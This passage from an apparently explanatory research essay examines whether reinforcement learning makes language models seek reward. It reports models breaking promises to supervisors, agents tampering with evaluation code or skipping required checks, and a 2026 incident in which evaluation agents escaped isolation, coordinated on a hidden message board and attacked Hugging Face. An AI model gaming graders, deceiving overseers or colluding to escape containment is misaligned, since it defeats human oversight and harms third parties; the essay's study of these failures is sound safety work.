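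They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
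|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. But its behavior had come to depend more on that belief, and copies of a model share their beliefs. Among 1,000 copies, changing the belief would raise the expected number of broken promises from 90 to 870. A developer who tested the model only when it believed that honesty was rewarded would see it improve during training.

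The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late versions favoured the grader over users or developers more strongly. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, training had little effect. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

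These experiments show that reward training can make a model rely more on an unwanted strategy. They do not show that preference fine-tuning does so, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the model's actions. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The DPO stage before RLVR may have prevented it, but the models and their reinforcement learning differ in too many other ways to tell.

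More varied training can preserve a wider range of actions, but it may not prevent reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking can emerge even if its starting probability is very low, provided the training is diverse enough.

For example, suppose training lasts 1,000 batches, split evenly among 100 kinds of task, and a strategy's log odds rise by 0.01 in each batch where it helps. A trick that works on only one kind of task gains 0.1, while a strategy that works on all of them gains 10. The general strategy can therefore overtake the tricks even if it starts out 1,000 times rarer, which is a gap of about 6.9 in log odds. With a single kind of task, both would gain 10 and the general strategy would stay behind.

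An agent could then use a different repair for every program and still choose each one for the same reason, that it expects the grader to approve. Measures of strategic diversity would not detect this shared reason, which might become visible only when the grader's criteria differed from what the user wanted.

### Exploits in related models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The agents had to process data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct files over several steps. They could cheat, for example by skipping a required check or altering the code that measured their performance. Thaman tested 13 models and recorded success and cheating separately, since an agent could cheat and still produce a correct result.

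The most relevant comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training Thaman describes as focused on supervised fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% interval: 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

V3's exploits also mainly used information that was not part of the task, while R1-Zero's mainly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. This does not establish that R1-Zero had more kinds of exploit, because V3 cheated too rarely to show many. The described design gives fewer than 300 scored cases per model, so V3's rate corresponds to about two exploits. The results for separate types of task are harder to interpret, because one exploit in about 60 scored steps per type would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the reported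 rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

Thaman presents the comparison as an association because the two models' entire post-training differs. It also provides little evidence about preference fine-tuning, since R1-Zero had none. If anything, the other models' results offer some support for the protective argument. GPT-4o and the newest Claude models, which had broader training for safety and helpfulness, cheated rarely or not at all on the standard tasks. The harder versions kept the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly.

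| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had higher rates on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two Claude models were too small to be significant on their own. Both Claude models had observed rates of zero on the standard tasks, which is compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%. The pattern fits the earlier example of an imperfect monitor, in which cheating became attractive when honest work was unlikely to succeed. Safety training seems to have made the strategies less likely in each run without removing them.

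The environment also affected how often agents used exploits. When Thaman restricted file access and protected the evaluation, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in success. A developer can therefore make some dangerous strategies unavailable without knowing which training stage made them likely.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the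 attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The incident shows why a failure rate per run can be misleading. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them took part in the attack, compared with 58% of the agents on the message board. Contact with other agents probably explains part of this difference, but the agents on the board were not a random sample. Those who found it were often already looking for a way to cheat, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

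The agents' plans also converged while the agents were running. At first, groups on the board pursued several projects for deceiving the scoring system. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. One agent strongly influenced the earlier projects. While active, it sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Many agents also acted on the same false belief about how OpenAI would check their results.

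The agents in these events came from several models and took different roles, so they were not identical copies. Their failures were not independent either, because the agents influenced each other, and hundreds could act on one agent's unusual idea. METR also found that the group achieved things its members could not have achieved alone. Even many repeated tests of isolated agents would have missed this risk.

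The incident is not evidence about preference fine-tuning in particular, because the agents had gone through several kinds of training and were not compared with the same models before the preference stage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release, so its training may differ from that of released models. The impossible tasks, the failed isolation and the messages from other agents could each have produced the same conduct in a model with more varied strategies. A more varied group of agents might have found the board sooner, or might have split into smaller projects and never organised an attack.

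Investigators could test these possibilities by running versions of the model from before and after preference fine-tuning in a sealed copy of the evaluation, with and without contact between agents. Each setup would need several runs, because one influential agent can change the outcome for all the others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and such an experiment would require that access.
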